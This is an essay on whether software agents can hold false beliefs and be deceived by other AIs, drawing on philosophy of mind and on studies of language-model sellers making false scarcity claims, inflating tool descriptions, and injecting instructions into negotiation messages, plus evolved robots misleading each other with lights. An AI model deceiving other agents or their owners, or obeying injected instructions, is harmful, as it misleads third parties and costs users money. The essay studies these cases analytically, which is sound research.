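# Whether a software agent can hold false beliefs and be deceived by another AI

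## What deception requires of its target

Deception is usually defined as intentionally causing a false belief, a definition philosophers developed for people. A software agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions, anything from a simple robot controller to a language model that can search the web and spend money. Such agents increasingly deal with one another, and some send false messages. Under this definition, one agent can deceive another only if the target can hold a false belief. There is no agreement on whether a program can, partly because there is no agreement on what a belief in a program would be.

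This report uses four more terms. An observation is anything that reaches the agent from outside, such as a message or a sensor reading. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on its observations. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and with the right tools it can act as a buyer or a seller.

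Suppose a purchasing program (the target) needs a spare part. A selling program (the signaller) offers the part for $120 and says that the stock is nearly gone, although the warehouse is full. The target pays the $120, but it would have paid $100 if it had waited a day. The false message has left it $20 worse off. Did the signaller deceive the target, or only cause it to pay more?

The example closely resembles published experiments. In *EvoEmo* (2025), a study of price negotiation between language models, seller agents optimised for profit threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and made false claims about demand. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) added the line "Only 2 items left in stock" to a product description and counted the trap as avoided if the shopper chose a product without that line. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and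 colleagues, 2025) used a mock shop that showed eight products at a time to agents running on three different language models, and attached "Only X Remaining" tags at random, with X between 1 and 5. Because the tags were random, a tendency to pick tagged products can be attributed to the tag. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tests a seller's cue against the price to find the point at which the two balance.

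These are good ways to measure how a scarcity message affects sales, but they don't show whether the agent came to believe anything about the stock.

### The traditional definition

According to the dictionary, to deceive is to cause someone to believe what is false. James Mahon, who goes through the rival definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), finds this too broad. A white object that looks red in a certain light would count as deceiving people, and so would a speaker who misleads someone by an honest mistake. The traditional definition therefore adds an intention: to deceive is to cause a false belief on purpose, knowing or believing that it is false. (Some philosophers still allow deception by accident. Many keep the word "mislead" for that.)

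Thomas Carson's definition, in his 2010 book on lying and deception, is slightly less strict about the deceiver, who need only lack the belief that the claim is true. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Under Carson's definition, he has deceived her, although he never believed that the bridge was unsafe.

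The difference matters for software. A sales program that keeps no record of stock might send "nearly gone" because the phrase has raised sales in the past. It then believes neither that the message is true nor that it is false, so it counts as deceiving under Carson's definition but not under the traditional one. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) starts from Carson's version to define deception for software agents.

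Under both Carson's definition and the traditional one, the target must come to believe something false, though Carson also counts keeping someone in a false belief they would otherwise have lost. Neither definition requires the target to be a person. Mahon notes that the traditional definition applies to anything capable of having beliefs, and he gives chimpanzees, dogs and infants as possible cases. Being a program therefore doesn't rule out the purchasing program as a target, but having no beliefs would.

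### Lying needs only a speaker

Philosophers call "deceive" a success verb. If the target sees through the message, the signaller has tried to deceive and failed. A lie does not have to be believed, so a child who knows she has homework but says she has none has lied even if she fools nobody. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, holds that all reasonable definitions of lying require the speaker to make an insincere statement, meaning one the speaker believes to be false or does not believe to be true.

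On the traditional definition of lying, the speaker must be addressing someone they take to be a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists robots, along with goldfish and dogs, among the audiences to whom one cannot lie. One can lie through a machine, by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine, but the lie is to people at the bank. On this definition, a seller who takes a purchasing program for a mere program cannot lie to it, but might still deceive it if it has beliefs.

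As the cash machine case suggests, the victim in the purchasing example is sometimes the program's owner. If the owner reads in the log that stock was low and believes it, the seller has deceived a human being through the program. But often nobody reads the log. The owner then loses $20 without ever having had a belief about the warehouse, and if the seller deceived anyone, it was the program.

Research on dishonest agents mostly counts statements, which are much easier to count than deceptions. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, went through 2,583 emails between language-model agents running rival vending-machine businesses in a simulation. They classed 12.6% as misaligned, and about 65% of those contained a false factual claim, mostly checked against the simulator's own log. They classified each email by what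 it does as a message, whatever happened afterwards. So the figure says nothing about how many recipients the senders took in. It is not a count of lies either. Among the false-claim emails with available reasoning, the main judge model found no explicit intent to mislead in any of 131. (The judge saw only summaries of the agents' reasoning, so some intent may have escaped it.)

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measures the target's credulity as well as the other side's honesty. Language models haggled over groceries, and in some trials only one side was told the other's price limit. A judge model scored the informed side for honesty and the uninformed side for credulity, each from 0 to 4. Honesty scores were close to 1, the score for claims that are misleading but technically true. Credulity scores ranged from about 2.3 to 2.7, slightly more trusting than the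 midpoint. Yet the informed side did worse. When a seller running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew both limits, the buyer got about 70% of the gains from the trade.

Buyers may still have been deceived, since a buyer can believe a false claim and bargain well anyway. A low opening bid, for instance, may help the buyer more than a correct view of the seller's costs. The result does show that a misleading message, a trusting reply and a profit do not always occur together, so none of them is a safe sign of deception. According to a footnote in the paper, readers should take words such as "lying" and "believing" as metaphors. That is a sensible precaution for a study of bargaining, but it leaves open whether the agents literally lie or believe anything.

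### Why it matters whether software can be a victim

A rule that an AI must not deceive protects only audiences that have beliefs, so a rule against false statements covers more cases. The two rules overlap a great deal when the audience is human, but they may not overlap at all when it is software. This difference matters because software agents are starting to sell to other agents.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up markets in which seller agents wrote descriptions of real data-collection tools and buyer agents chose a tool from the descriptions alone. The sellers' only instruction was to get selected more often. When Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of five seller models, wrote the descriptions, about half of the claims in them did not appear in the sample output it had been shown, and the buyers' success rate on questions about Amazon products fell from 89% to about 30%. Tang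 and colleagues argue that honesty toward third parties such as these buyers is part of safety alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, and that existing tests mostly check honesty toward whoever the model is talking to.

A reader can agree that the sellers caused harm and still not know which rule they broke. If buyer agents have no beliefs, a ban on deception does not cover what the sellers did to them and would have to be reworded.

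### Other ways of getting the $20

A seller that wants the extra money can use means other than a false message. Some of them leave the target in much the same state as deception would, so distinguishing them from deception takes some care.

Another AI could break into the purchasing program and change the number stored there for remaining stock. Mahon would not call this deceiving, because on his view the deceiver has to bring about evidence and the target has to form the false belief based on that evidence. For example, Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book that purports to prove there are vampires in England and Ben reads it and is convinced, but not if he operates on Ben's brain so that Ben wakes up with the same belief.

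Carson leaves room for a definition on which any way of causing a false belief counts as deception, including drugs and brain stimulation. In his review of Carson's *Lying and Deception* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mahon moves partly towards this view, granting that implanting a falsehood in a sleeping person's brain should at least be considered a candidate. Such cases are rare for people but common for programs, because anyone with the right password can edit a program's memory. The evidence condition therefore seems worth keeping for programs. Without it, many database intrusions would count as deception, and the definition would miss a practical difference. A target can guard against false messages by checking them against other sources, but weighing messages carefully does not protect it from someone who rewrites the conclusions it reaches.

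Jamming is different again. If the seller blocks the feed that reports warehouse levels, the target has no reading, and having no reading is not the same as having a wrong one. Philosophers disagree about the human version. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted it as deception to prevent someone from gaining a true belief; Mahon replies that this keeps a person in the dark, which is something else. (If the seller replaces the feed with false numbers, that is forged evidence and belongs with the false message.)

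Some of what happened in the tool markets looks more like jamming a signal than lying successfully. As sellers under Gemini 3.8 Flash copied one another, their descriptions grew so alike that buyers took the first tool listed for 61–79% of the questions. A buyer choosing that way may have taken every description as true or may have got no information from any of them, and the success rate is the same in both cases.

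The seller could also give an order. If the message reads "raise your limit to $120" and the program obeys, the seller has made no claim about the stock. Instruction and persuasion also differed in their effects when *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) had language models bargain on a user's behalf against a counterparty that applied various kinds of pressure. Instructions injected into the counterparty's messages raised the rate of breaches, such as giving away a sensitive fact, by 16 percentage points. Urgency raised it by 1 point, which could easily be chance. But a program that obeys because it takes the message to come from its owner may have a false belief about who sent it, and in that case it has been deceived about the sender, though not about the stock.

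Last, the seller might send an input that triggers a fault, such as a malformed price field that the program misreads as a discount. Any string with the same defect would have had the same effect, whatever the seller claimed in it about the warehouse.

### Four questions for any target

What remains, once these other routes are out of the way, comes to four questions that one can put to any target.

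1. Does it have a state that stands for some fact?
2. Can that state be false?
3. Did another agent's signal make it false?
4. Does the state guide action, so that learning the truth would change what the target does?

Two versions of the purchasing program are enough to illustrate them, though many different designs would pay $120 on reading "nearly gone".

The first has a one-line policy: if the offer contains the phrase "nearly gone", accept any price up to $120; otherwise wait a day.

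The second program keeps a credence *c* that the part will sell out before tomorrow. It can buy the part now for $120 or wait until tomorrow, when it will pay $100 if the part is still there and $150 elsewhere if it isn't. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 100(1 − *c*) + 150*c*, or 100 + 50*c*, so buying now is better whenever *c* is above 0.4. Before the message, *c* is 0.1 and the expected cost of waiting is $105, so the program would wait. The message raises *c* to 0.8. The program then calculates an expected cost of $140 for waiting, so it buys now.

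On the first question, the second program's credence stands for something about the warehouse. The program updates it when news of the stock comes in and uses it as an estimate of whether the stock will last. The phrase-matching program has at most a flag that records whether the words "nearly gone" were in the message. That flag stands for a fact about the message, and it is correct because the words were there. The phrase-matcher has therefore lost $20 without being wrong about anything, so the second question does not apply to it.

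The second question is also slightly awkward for the other program. If its credence that the warehouse is empty is 0.8 and the warehouse is full, that credence is inaccurate but not strictly false. One remedy is to speak of accuracy instead of falsity. Ward and colleagues instead ask what the agent accepts, meaning what it acts on as though it were certain. They concede that a yes-or-no notion of belief may measure deception less precisely than a continuous one.

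The third question is whether the error is due to the signaller. If a broken sensor had already pushed *c* to 0.8 and the message had changed nothing, the program would be just as wrong and pay just as much, but the seller would not have deceived it. On Carson's version, the seller would have deceived the program if it had been about to correct itself and the message stopped it.

The fourth question tests whether a state affects what the agent does. If the second program receives a reliable count of 4,000 parts in the warehouse, *c* falls to nearly zero, waiting costs about $100, and the program waits. The phrase-matcher still pays $120 when it receives the same count along with the same message, because its policy doesn't use the count. Ward and colleagues include this test in their definition of belief, under which an agent believes something if it acts as though it knew the thing to be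 true and would have acted differently had it known the thing to be false. The test also excludes a program that writes "stock: 3" in a report but sets its bids by the day of the week.

On the day of the sale, the two programs receive the same message and pay the same price, so they look identical from outside. Only the second meets the conditions for being deceived, and finding this out requires either reading the code or running a further experiment with the warehouse count. If the buyer is a language model, reading the code is mostly not an option, because nobody wrote a variable called *c* into it. The model might be responding to the evidence about stock or to a familiar sales phrase. Some philosophers would object that these conditions are too strict, and that even the phrase-matcher believes something if treating it as a believer predicts what it does.

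## What it would mean for a program to believe something

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system believes something if treating it as a believer predicts what it does. He first worked out this idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), from the point of view of a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move.

The opponent could start from the hardware, using the state of every part and the laws of nature to follow the electrical energy through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. Dennett calls this the physical stance. Predicting a computer this way would work in principle but take far too long, and people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a machine won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

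In the design stance, the opponent predicts the computer's moves by tracing the program's instructions, ignoring the hardware and assuming that every part works. People predict when an alarm clock will ring in the same way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. By 1971, the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way.

That leaves the intentional stance, in which the opponent treats the machine as a rational player with the goals of chess and information about the position, works out what such a player would do, and predicts that move. The prediction can be useful without being exact. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that perhaps only half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have any merit.

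A chess program's information about the board may be wrong. Suppose the operator mistypes a move, so the program has a knight on the wrong square. Anyone who knows about the mistake can predict the program's next move by working out what would be best on the board as typed. It is natural to say that the program believes the knight is on that square.

Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs is to start with the truths that matter to the system's goals and that its experience has made available. A false belief then needs a special history, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone believes a false story because he correctly believes that Jones told it to him and that Jones is clever. Dennett lists deliberate fraud as one way a falsehood can start. So a system needs many true beliefs that can lead to a false one before it can be deceived, and some programs don't have them.

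### What makes an ascription true

In 1971 Dennett declined to say whether a chess-playing computer really has beliefs. He wrote that its states could be called beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots" without changing the predictions of its moves. Those predictions are enough for playing chess against it, but they don't settle whether one program can deceive another. If a selling program causes a false state of this kind in a buying program, it has deceived the buyer only if that state is a belief.

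Ten years later, Dennett took a firmer position in *True Believers*, where he argued that a believer is any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity. Such a system believes that a warehouse is nearly empty if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes that belief. It can be true that the system believes this even if nobody finds a matching sentence inside the machine.

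Dennett counts something as a believer only if attributing beliefs to it adds predictive power. This rules out a lectern. One could predict that it will stay where it is by supposing that it thinks it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but everyone already knew that it would do nothing and chose the beliefs to fit. Dennett does include the thermostat, which switches off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough, though he calls it as degenerate a case as one could take seriously.

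A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With different attachments the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so the most one can say is that it believes some A to be too F or too G. Dennett imagines improving it. He gives it a camera that can pick out people huddled and shivering, hearing so that people can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably a cold place. It also chooses and buys its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the machine could do without a rebuild, and makes its states more definitely about the heat in one particular room. Dennett finds no point where real representation begins, and sees people as much further along the same progression.

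If belief comes in degrees like this, being deceived presumably does too, so the seller may have deceived the purchasing program only slightly.

### Whether deception depends on who is watching

Suppose a shop clerk can predict a purchasing program only by assuming it has beliefs, while the engineer who wrote it can predict it line by line from its code. If the program has beliefs from the clerk's point of view but not from the engineer's, then a false message deceives it only from the clerk's point of view. A seller could then avoid being guilty of deception by studying the program's code.

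Dennett admits that his earlier writing invited this reading, and he rejects it. He holds that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict human beings atom by atom. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and foresee every movement of his fingers on the telephone. Many other finger movements, or another broker, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians see only the movements, they miss this pattern, which exists whether or not they need it.

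*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes the idea more exact with six printed frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed them all, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form a row of five black squares. Dennett then added different amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A nearly clean frame needs far fewer, because one can send the printing rule and a short list of wrong dots. For the noisiest frame, that list is so long that using the rule saves nothing. On this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if no one ever finds that description.

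The same test would work on a log of 10,000 purchases. If "it wants to pay little and believes the stock reports" plus a list of exceptions reproduces the log in much less space than listing every purchase, the log contains the pattern of belief, whether the engineer or the clerk reads it. The engineer also has the source code, which may be shorter still, but for Dennett the presence of one pattern does not rule out another.

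I find this a good answer to the worry about clever observers, but it leaves a smaller worry in place.

When two interpretations predict a system's behavior equally well, Dennett accepts that there is no fact about which beliefs the system has. He thinks such ties hardly ever matter for humans, for the same reason that a long coded message rarely has two solutions. A simple program is more like a short message, so ties should be more common. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how far Dennett is committed to the reality of beliefs, and proposes a stricter test, in which a short program must be able to compute the interpretation from the physical system. An interpretation would fail if it were so elaborate that most of its structure came from the interpreter rather than the system.

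### Functionalism

Dennett starts from behaviour, whereas functionalism holds that a state is a belief because of its role: what causes it, how it combines with goals, and what it makes the system do. On this view, the system's internal organisation matters regardless of what the system is made of, so being made of silicon does not rule out having beliefs.

The two views disagree about a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. It contains a vast table with a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length, and it looks up each reply. It would talk like a person, and someone could predict its behavior well by treating it as a believer. But a functionalist can say that the machine believes nothing, because it has no state that changes with the evidence and then combines with different goals to produce different actions.

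Functionalists disagree about where to get the description of a belief's role. Some, following David Lewis, take it from folk psychology, which is everyday knowledge such as that people who look into an empty fridge come to believe it is empty, and go shopping if they also want to eat. Others take it from scientific psychology, so a state counts as a belief only if it behaves as experiments show human beliefs do, including in how memory stores and loses them.

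Block argued in 1978 that the everyday version attributes mental states to too many things and the scientific version to too few. A short program might fill a loosely described everyday role, while an intelligent Martian might fail the scientific test merely because its memory works differently from ours. The scientific version seems especially ill suited to deception. If a Martian acted on a forged map and walked into a trap, nearly everyone would agree that the forger had deceived it, without needing to know how its memory works.

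### Beliefs as inner representations

A stricter view is that believing something requires an inner representation of it, which the system uses as believers use their beliefs. In Jerry Fodor's version, the representation resembles a sentence in what he called a language of thought. Its parts stand for things and properties, and can recombine into other thoughts.

Dennett elsewhere describes a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. No line of the program contained that advice. The tendency came from many other rules working together. Dennett holds that the remark can be literally true because it predicts how the program plays. On Fodor's view, the program has no such belief, so nobody could have deceived it into holding one.

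Dennett expected some version of the language of thought to be true of humans, since nobody had another good explanation of how a finite brain handles endlessly many new situations. But he treated it as a hypothesis about how the brain produces the pattern of belief, and the pattern would exist even if the hypothesis were false.

To believe something, a system must also be able to use its representation of it. Dennett gives the example of a man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but can't read English. The man has the information in a sense, but not in the way a chess program must have the position to choose a move. The same is true of a purchasing program and a stock count in a file it never opens.

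The representational test is easier for language agents to pass. A language agent is a language model joined to a memory, in which it keeps observations and plans as ordinary sentences. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), argue that such agents have beliefs according to a wide range of theories. On representational theories, the sentences in memory are good candidates for beliefs, because new observations change them and they shape what the agent does next. On theories that equate belief with dispositions, the agent tends to act and speak as someone with the belief would. The argument is weaker for a language model without this memory, because any beliefs would have to be found in the network itself.

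### Berger's g-beliefs

Tom-Felix Berger, who now publishes as Thormann, has proposed a way round the dispute over what counts as a real belief. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a paper still in draft, defines a "g-belief", short for generalised belief, and a matching "g-desire". Roughly, a g-belief guides behaviour toward the system's goals, given the situation that it represents. There are two conditions:

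1. The g-belief that *p* and the g-desire for *q* together have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is true.
2. Either state can change while the other stays the same, and each such change makes a difference to the behaviour.

A thermostat passes this test. With a target of 20 degrees, it turns the heating on when it reads 17 and off when it reads 22. It also turns the heating off if the reading stays at 17 and someone lowers the target to 15. Its g-beliefs are all of the form "the temperature is *x*", so their content is very limited.

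For a state to count as a belief, it must be able to lead to different actions when goals differ. A table has no such state. Its four legs keep it steady so that people can sit at it, but it can't drop a leg when someone wants to keep people from sitting there. An animal's alarm call also fails this test if it always triggers the same flight, because the call then doesn't separate the information that a predator is near from the command to run.

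"Function" here means the reason the state exists, such as a designer's intention or its usefulness in training. This allows for error, because a state whose function is to match the temperature can still fail to match it. Thormann also allows for g-beliefs that are useful because they are false. For example, a chat model trained to please might hold the g-belief that every user's idea is brilliant. G-beliefs don't require a mind or consciousness, and they can be less accurate and less consistent than beliefs proper.

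On Thormann's definition, one agent strategically deceives another if three conditions hold. First, its behaviour causes the other agent to g-believe something false or keeps it from g-believing the truth. Second, the deceiver itself g-believes the truth. Third, the deceiver behaves this way because it g-desires the other's error and g-believes that the behaviour will produce it. According to a footnote, the target needs only g-beliefs so that the definition can cover deception between AIs or between animals. The same footnote appears in an abstract published under the name Berger.

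The definition sets much stricter conditions for the deceiver than for the victim. Thormann notes that a thermostat can't strategically deceive anyone, because it has no g-beliefs about what others g-believe. But little in the definition prevents it from being deceived. If a robot that wants the heating off holds a warm lamp next to the sensor, the thermostat reads 25 degrees in an 18-degree room and shuts down the boiler. If the robot meets the conditions for a deceiver and the thermostat counts as an agent, the robot has strategically deceived it.

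Thin beliefs like a thermostat's seem enough for deception only if the target can also weigh one piece of evidence against another. Mahon's condition that a deceived target must form its belief on the basis of evidence is hard to apply to a thermostat with one sensor, which cannot check its reading against anything. Holding a lamp to it is much like flipping its switch by hand. One could still accept this as deception, since the lamp works through a false reading, unlike smashing the thermostat or cutting its wires. A second sensor across the room would guard against the lamp and begin to give the thermostat a way to compare evidence.

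### Davidson on knowing that one can be wrong

Donald Davidson agreed with Dennett that we find out what others believe by interpreting what they do and say, but he denied that dogs have beliefs. In *Rational Animals* (1982) he argues that a believer must understand that beliefs can be mistaken. Suppose a man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. His surprise involves noticing that his belief was false, and he could not notice this without the concept of a belief as something that can be false. Davidson thought that no one could have beliefs without being open to such surprises, and that only creatures who interpret one another's speech acquire this concept.

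It follows that infants have no beliefs until they have language, and that dogs and chimpanzees never have any. Under the traditional definition of deception, then, nobody can deceive them, so a man who pretends to throw a ball and hides it behind his back has not deceived his dog.

Davidson used a story of Norman Malcolm's to question whether a dog can have beliefs. A dog chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has slipped into a neighbouring maple. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, but it seems absurd to ask whether the dog believes that the cat is in the oldest tree. Davidson suggested that if nothing settles whether the dog believes the cat is in the oak or in the oldest tree, we should doubt that it believes either.

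But the cat isn't in that tree, however one describes the tree, so the dog's state can be wrong about where the cat is even if it is vague about other things. Making a mistake also seems to take less than knowing what a mistake is. If the dog hears the cat in the maple and runs over there, it has corrected its error without thinking about error. Deception requires a target that can be wrong, which is less demanding than Davidson's condition that the target understand it can be wrong.

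Davidson's condition is also hard to apply to programs. A programmer can easily make a buying agent log its past errors and trust a seller less after each one. Davidson would presumably not count that as grasping the idea of a mistake, since he tied the idea to conversation. Language models converse and discuss their own mistakes fluently, but whether they mean what they say is disputed.

### Searle on borrowed meaning

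John Searle thought that neither behaviour nor the right organisation is enough for belief. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines someone who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another. People outside pass in questions and get back answers as good as a native speaker's. The person in the room understands none of it, and Searle argues that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either, because it has nothing the person lacks. In his view, the symbols have meaning only because the people outside give them one.

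On Searle's view, a number in a purchasing program's memory is about stock only because the program's owner interprets it that way. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. Searle replied that the study of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't.

Unlike Davidson, Searle allowed that animals and infants can have beliefs, because he held that brains produce meaning through their biological powers. On his view, one can therefore deceive a dog or a small child, but not a program, however it behaves.

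A common reply to Searle is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and would still not understand Chinese. Another reply is to put the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, but Searle thought the cameras would only supply more symbols.

Dennett's improved thermostat is a better reply, because it addresses the claim that the meaning is borrowed. Even the simple thermostat's state is about one particular boiler because someone attached it to that boiler, not because of how anybody reads it. Once a machine has so many connections to its surroundings that it would work almost nowhere else, its users have little control over what its states are about. Training reduces that control further, because a state that was shaped in training because it tracked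 low stock has that function even if no user knows it exists.

Searle could still object that a program's internal state can track something without meaning anything. If he is right, the program has no beliefs, so no one can deceive it with a false stock figure.

### The two purchasing programs again

The phrase-matching program, which pays up to $120 whenever it reads "nearly gone", is a poor candidate for having beliefs on almost every account. Someone who adopts Dennett's stance and ascribes to it the belief that stock is low will predict the purchase correctly, but will wrongly expect it to wait if a reliable count shows plenty of stock. They would predict its behavior better from its one-line rule. A functionalist will add that its flag responds only to those two words and not to any other evidence about stock. On a representational theory, the flag most naturally represents the words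 rather than the stock level.

Whether the program has g-beliefs is less clear. As it stands, it has no separate goal that could change while the flag stays the same, so it fails Thormann's second condition, like the alarm call. But if the owner could switch it between saving money and avoiding delay, and the programmer had chosen the phrase because it usually means that stock is low, the flag might be a false g-belief about the stock. Whether the program had been wrong or had merely lost $20 would then depend on the switch and on why the programmer chose the phrase.

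Dennett would count the second program, with its credence *c* that the part will sell out, as a modest believer. "Nearly gone", "last three" and a forged stock report can all raise *c* and lead to the same purchase, and a reliable count can reverse that decision. We can predict all of this by treating the program as a buyer with an opinion about stock. That opinion is only loosely about stock, since the formula 100 + 50*c* would work equally well for theatre tickets at the same prices. An interpreter who sees only behaviour needs trials with varied messages like these to tell the program from the phrase-matcher. David Chalmers, as Thormann reports, describes a kind of interpretation that also considers a system's inner computations, and an interpreter using it could tell the two programs apart by reading the code.

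For a functionalist who starts from folk psychology, *c* plays the central part of a belief's role, because evidence changes it and it combines with the aim of paying less. It lacks much of the rest of that role, since the program can't conclude that the supplier is in trouble or tell anyone why it bought. A functionalist who goes by human psychology will deny that *c* is a belief. Fodor probably will too, because *c* is a single number with no parts to recombine, although a looser representational theory could accept it as a belief. The number easily passes Thormann's test, since the program waits if *c* falls to 0.1 and buys nothing if the owner cancels the job, even when *c* is 0.8.

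Davidson would deny that the buying program has a belief, because it never registers that its earlier estimate was a mistake. Searle would deny it because the number means something only to the people who use the program. If the buyer is instead a language agent that writes "the part is almost sold out" in its memory and acts on the note, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument implies that it has a false belief about the stock. Searle would still disagree, since he would regard the note as just another string of symbols.

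## Robots that misled each other with light signals

Some robots with controllers hardly more complicated than the phrase-matching program have misled one another. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put groups of ten robots in a square arena three metres on each side, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Food and poison gave off the same red light, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. For every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison. Only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food at once.

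Each robot had a 360-degree camera and a ring that it could light up blue without penalty. The light had no preprogrammed meaning.

The controller had ten inputs. Two came from floor sensors, one for food and one for poison, and the other eight measured the red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's view. Every input connected directly to three outputs, which set the speeds of the left and right tracks and switched the blue ring on or off. To get each output, the controller multiplied every input by a weight between −1 and 1, added the results and mapped the total to the same range. The thirty weights stayed the same throughout a robot's life.

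### How the signals evolved

The weights started out random. In a physics simulation, 100 colonies of ten robots foraged for ten one-minute trials. A program then bred the next generation from the best fifth, mixing and mutating some of the weights. This went on for 500 generations. The evolved controllers behaved the same way when the researchers loaded them into real robots.

The researchers varied whether the robots in a colony were clones or unrelated, and whether the program selected the best individual robots or the best whole colonies. They ran each of the four combinations in 20 separate populations.

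In three of the four setups, colonies did better with blue lights than without. When the robots were clones and the program selected whole colonies, 12 of the 20 populations came to light up near the food and approach blue light. The other eight lit up near the poison, and seven of those avoided blue light. Populations that signalled at the food scored about 260 points per robot, compared with 197 for those that signalled at the poison.

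The result was different when unrelated robots competed as individuals, because a robot that drew others to the food risked losing its own place there. In all 20 populations, robots tended to light up far from the food, and colonies scored lower than colonies with their lights disabled. In 17 of the 20, robots still tended to approach blue light. Floreano and colleagues measured this by placing a robot half a metre from a stationary, lit one and checking whether it had moved closer after ten time steps.

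The researchers suggested a historical explanation. Early robots lit up at random, but once robots could find the food and stay there, their gathering made blue light more common near it. Approaching blue light therefore helped robots find food. Robots that lit up elsewhere could then exploit this habit to draw others away and reduce competition at the food.

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested the first half of this explanation by making robots light up at random half the time. The light was soon stronger near the food, and after generation 9 the robots significantly favoured approaching the light.

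The researchers then let the lighting evolve and measured how much the blue light revealed about where the food was. They ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by the amount of blue light and recorded how often the food lay in each. Their index is 1 − *H*/ln 4, where *H* is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of those frequencies. It is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any of the ranked quarters and 1 if it is always in the same one. The index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell sharply as robots stopped lighting up near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up there.

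The information in the light never disappeared completely. As the light became less useful, robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by lighting up at the food, and selection against doing so weakened. Robots also kept some attraction to blue light, which averaged 0.06 on a scale from −1 (always retreating) to 1 (always approaching), compared with 0.2 when the lights were random.

These later results look more like hiding than luring. The robots cut their light most near the food, and on average the remaining light still gave a weak clue to where the food was. But a robot that followed a blue light into an empty part of the arena went the wrong way, because its habit of following such lights had evolved when they were a better guide to food.

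### Whether the receiving robot has a belief about food

Suppose a robot sees a blue light on its left and drives towards it, but there is no food there. The robot's input for blue light on the left is correct, because the light is there. The same is true of the red inputs.

Only the floor-sensor input for food stands for food specifically. It reads 1 while the robot is on the grey paper, then fades after the robot leaves, losing half its value in about two-thirds of a second. The fading trace can be out of date. Robots sometimes pushed each other off the food, for example, and the trace would still have been high for a moment afterwards. But a push isn't a signal, and blue light couldn't change the trace.

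The robot's weights are better described as its policy than as a belief. Selection favoured a link from blue light to the tracks because blue light was associated with food, and one could read that link as a belief that blue light marks food. However, nothing a robot observes during its life can change the link. Thormann's definition of a g-belief also requires a separate goal that could change while the link stayed the same. The robot has no such goal, so an engineer could make it avoid food only by changing the weights.

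The controller does only a little arithmetic between detecting the light and moving the robot. If the weight from the left-hand blue input to the right track is 0.5 and the input reads 0.4, the light adds 0.2 to the total for the right track, which tends to turn the robot left. It adds the same 0.2 even if the robot has just left the food or is standing on poison. The controller never combines the lights and the floor sensors into an estimate of where the food is before choosing a direction, unlike the second purchasing program, which combines its evidence into the credence *c* before choosing whether to buy.

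The answer to the first two questions is therefore no for the misleading light, because the robot has no state about the food's location that the light could make false. The third question, whether another agent's signal caused the error, doesn't apply without a false state, though the signal did cause the wrong turn. On the fourth question, nobody can tell this robot that the food is in the other corner, because its food sensor works only on contact. If it drives onto the food, the sensor may outweigh the light's effect on its steering, but its response to blue light stays the same.

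Someone taking Dennett's intentional stance could still predict the turn by supposing that the robot wants food and believes the food is near the light. But supposing that the robot wants to be near blue light predicts the same turn. Dennett accepts that in ties like this, there is no fact about which belief a system has.

Something more like learning happened across generations, although no individual robot corrected a mistake. Once the light became less informative, robots that followed it less left more descendants, so attraction to it fell.

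### Defining deception without belief

Biologists have the same problem with animals whose beliefs are hard to establish. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, build on a 1986 definition by Robert Mitchell and count a signal as deceptive under three conditions:

1. A receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller.
2. The receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X.
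3. X is not the case.

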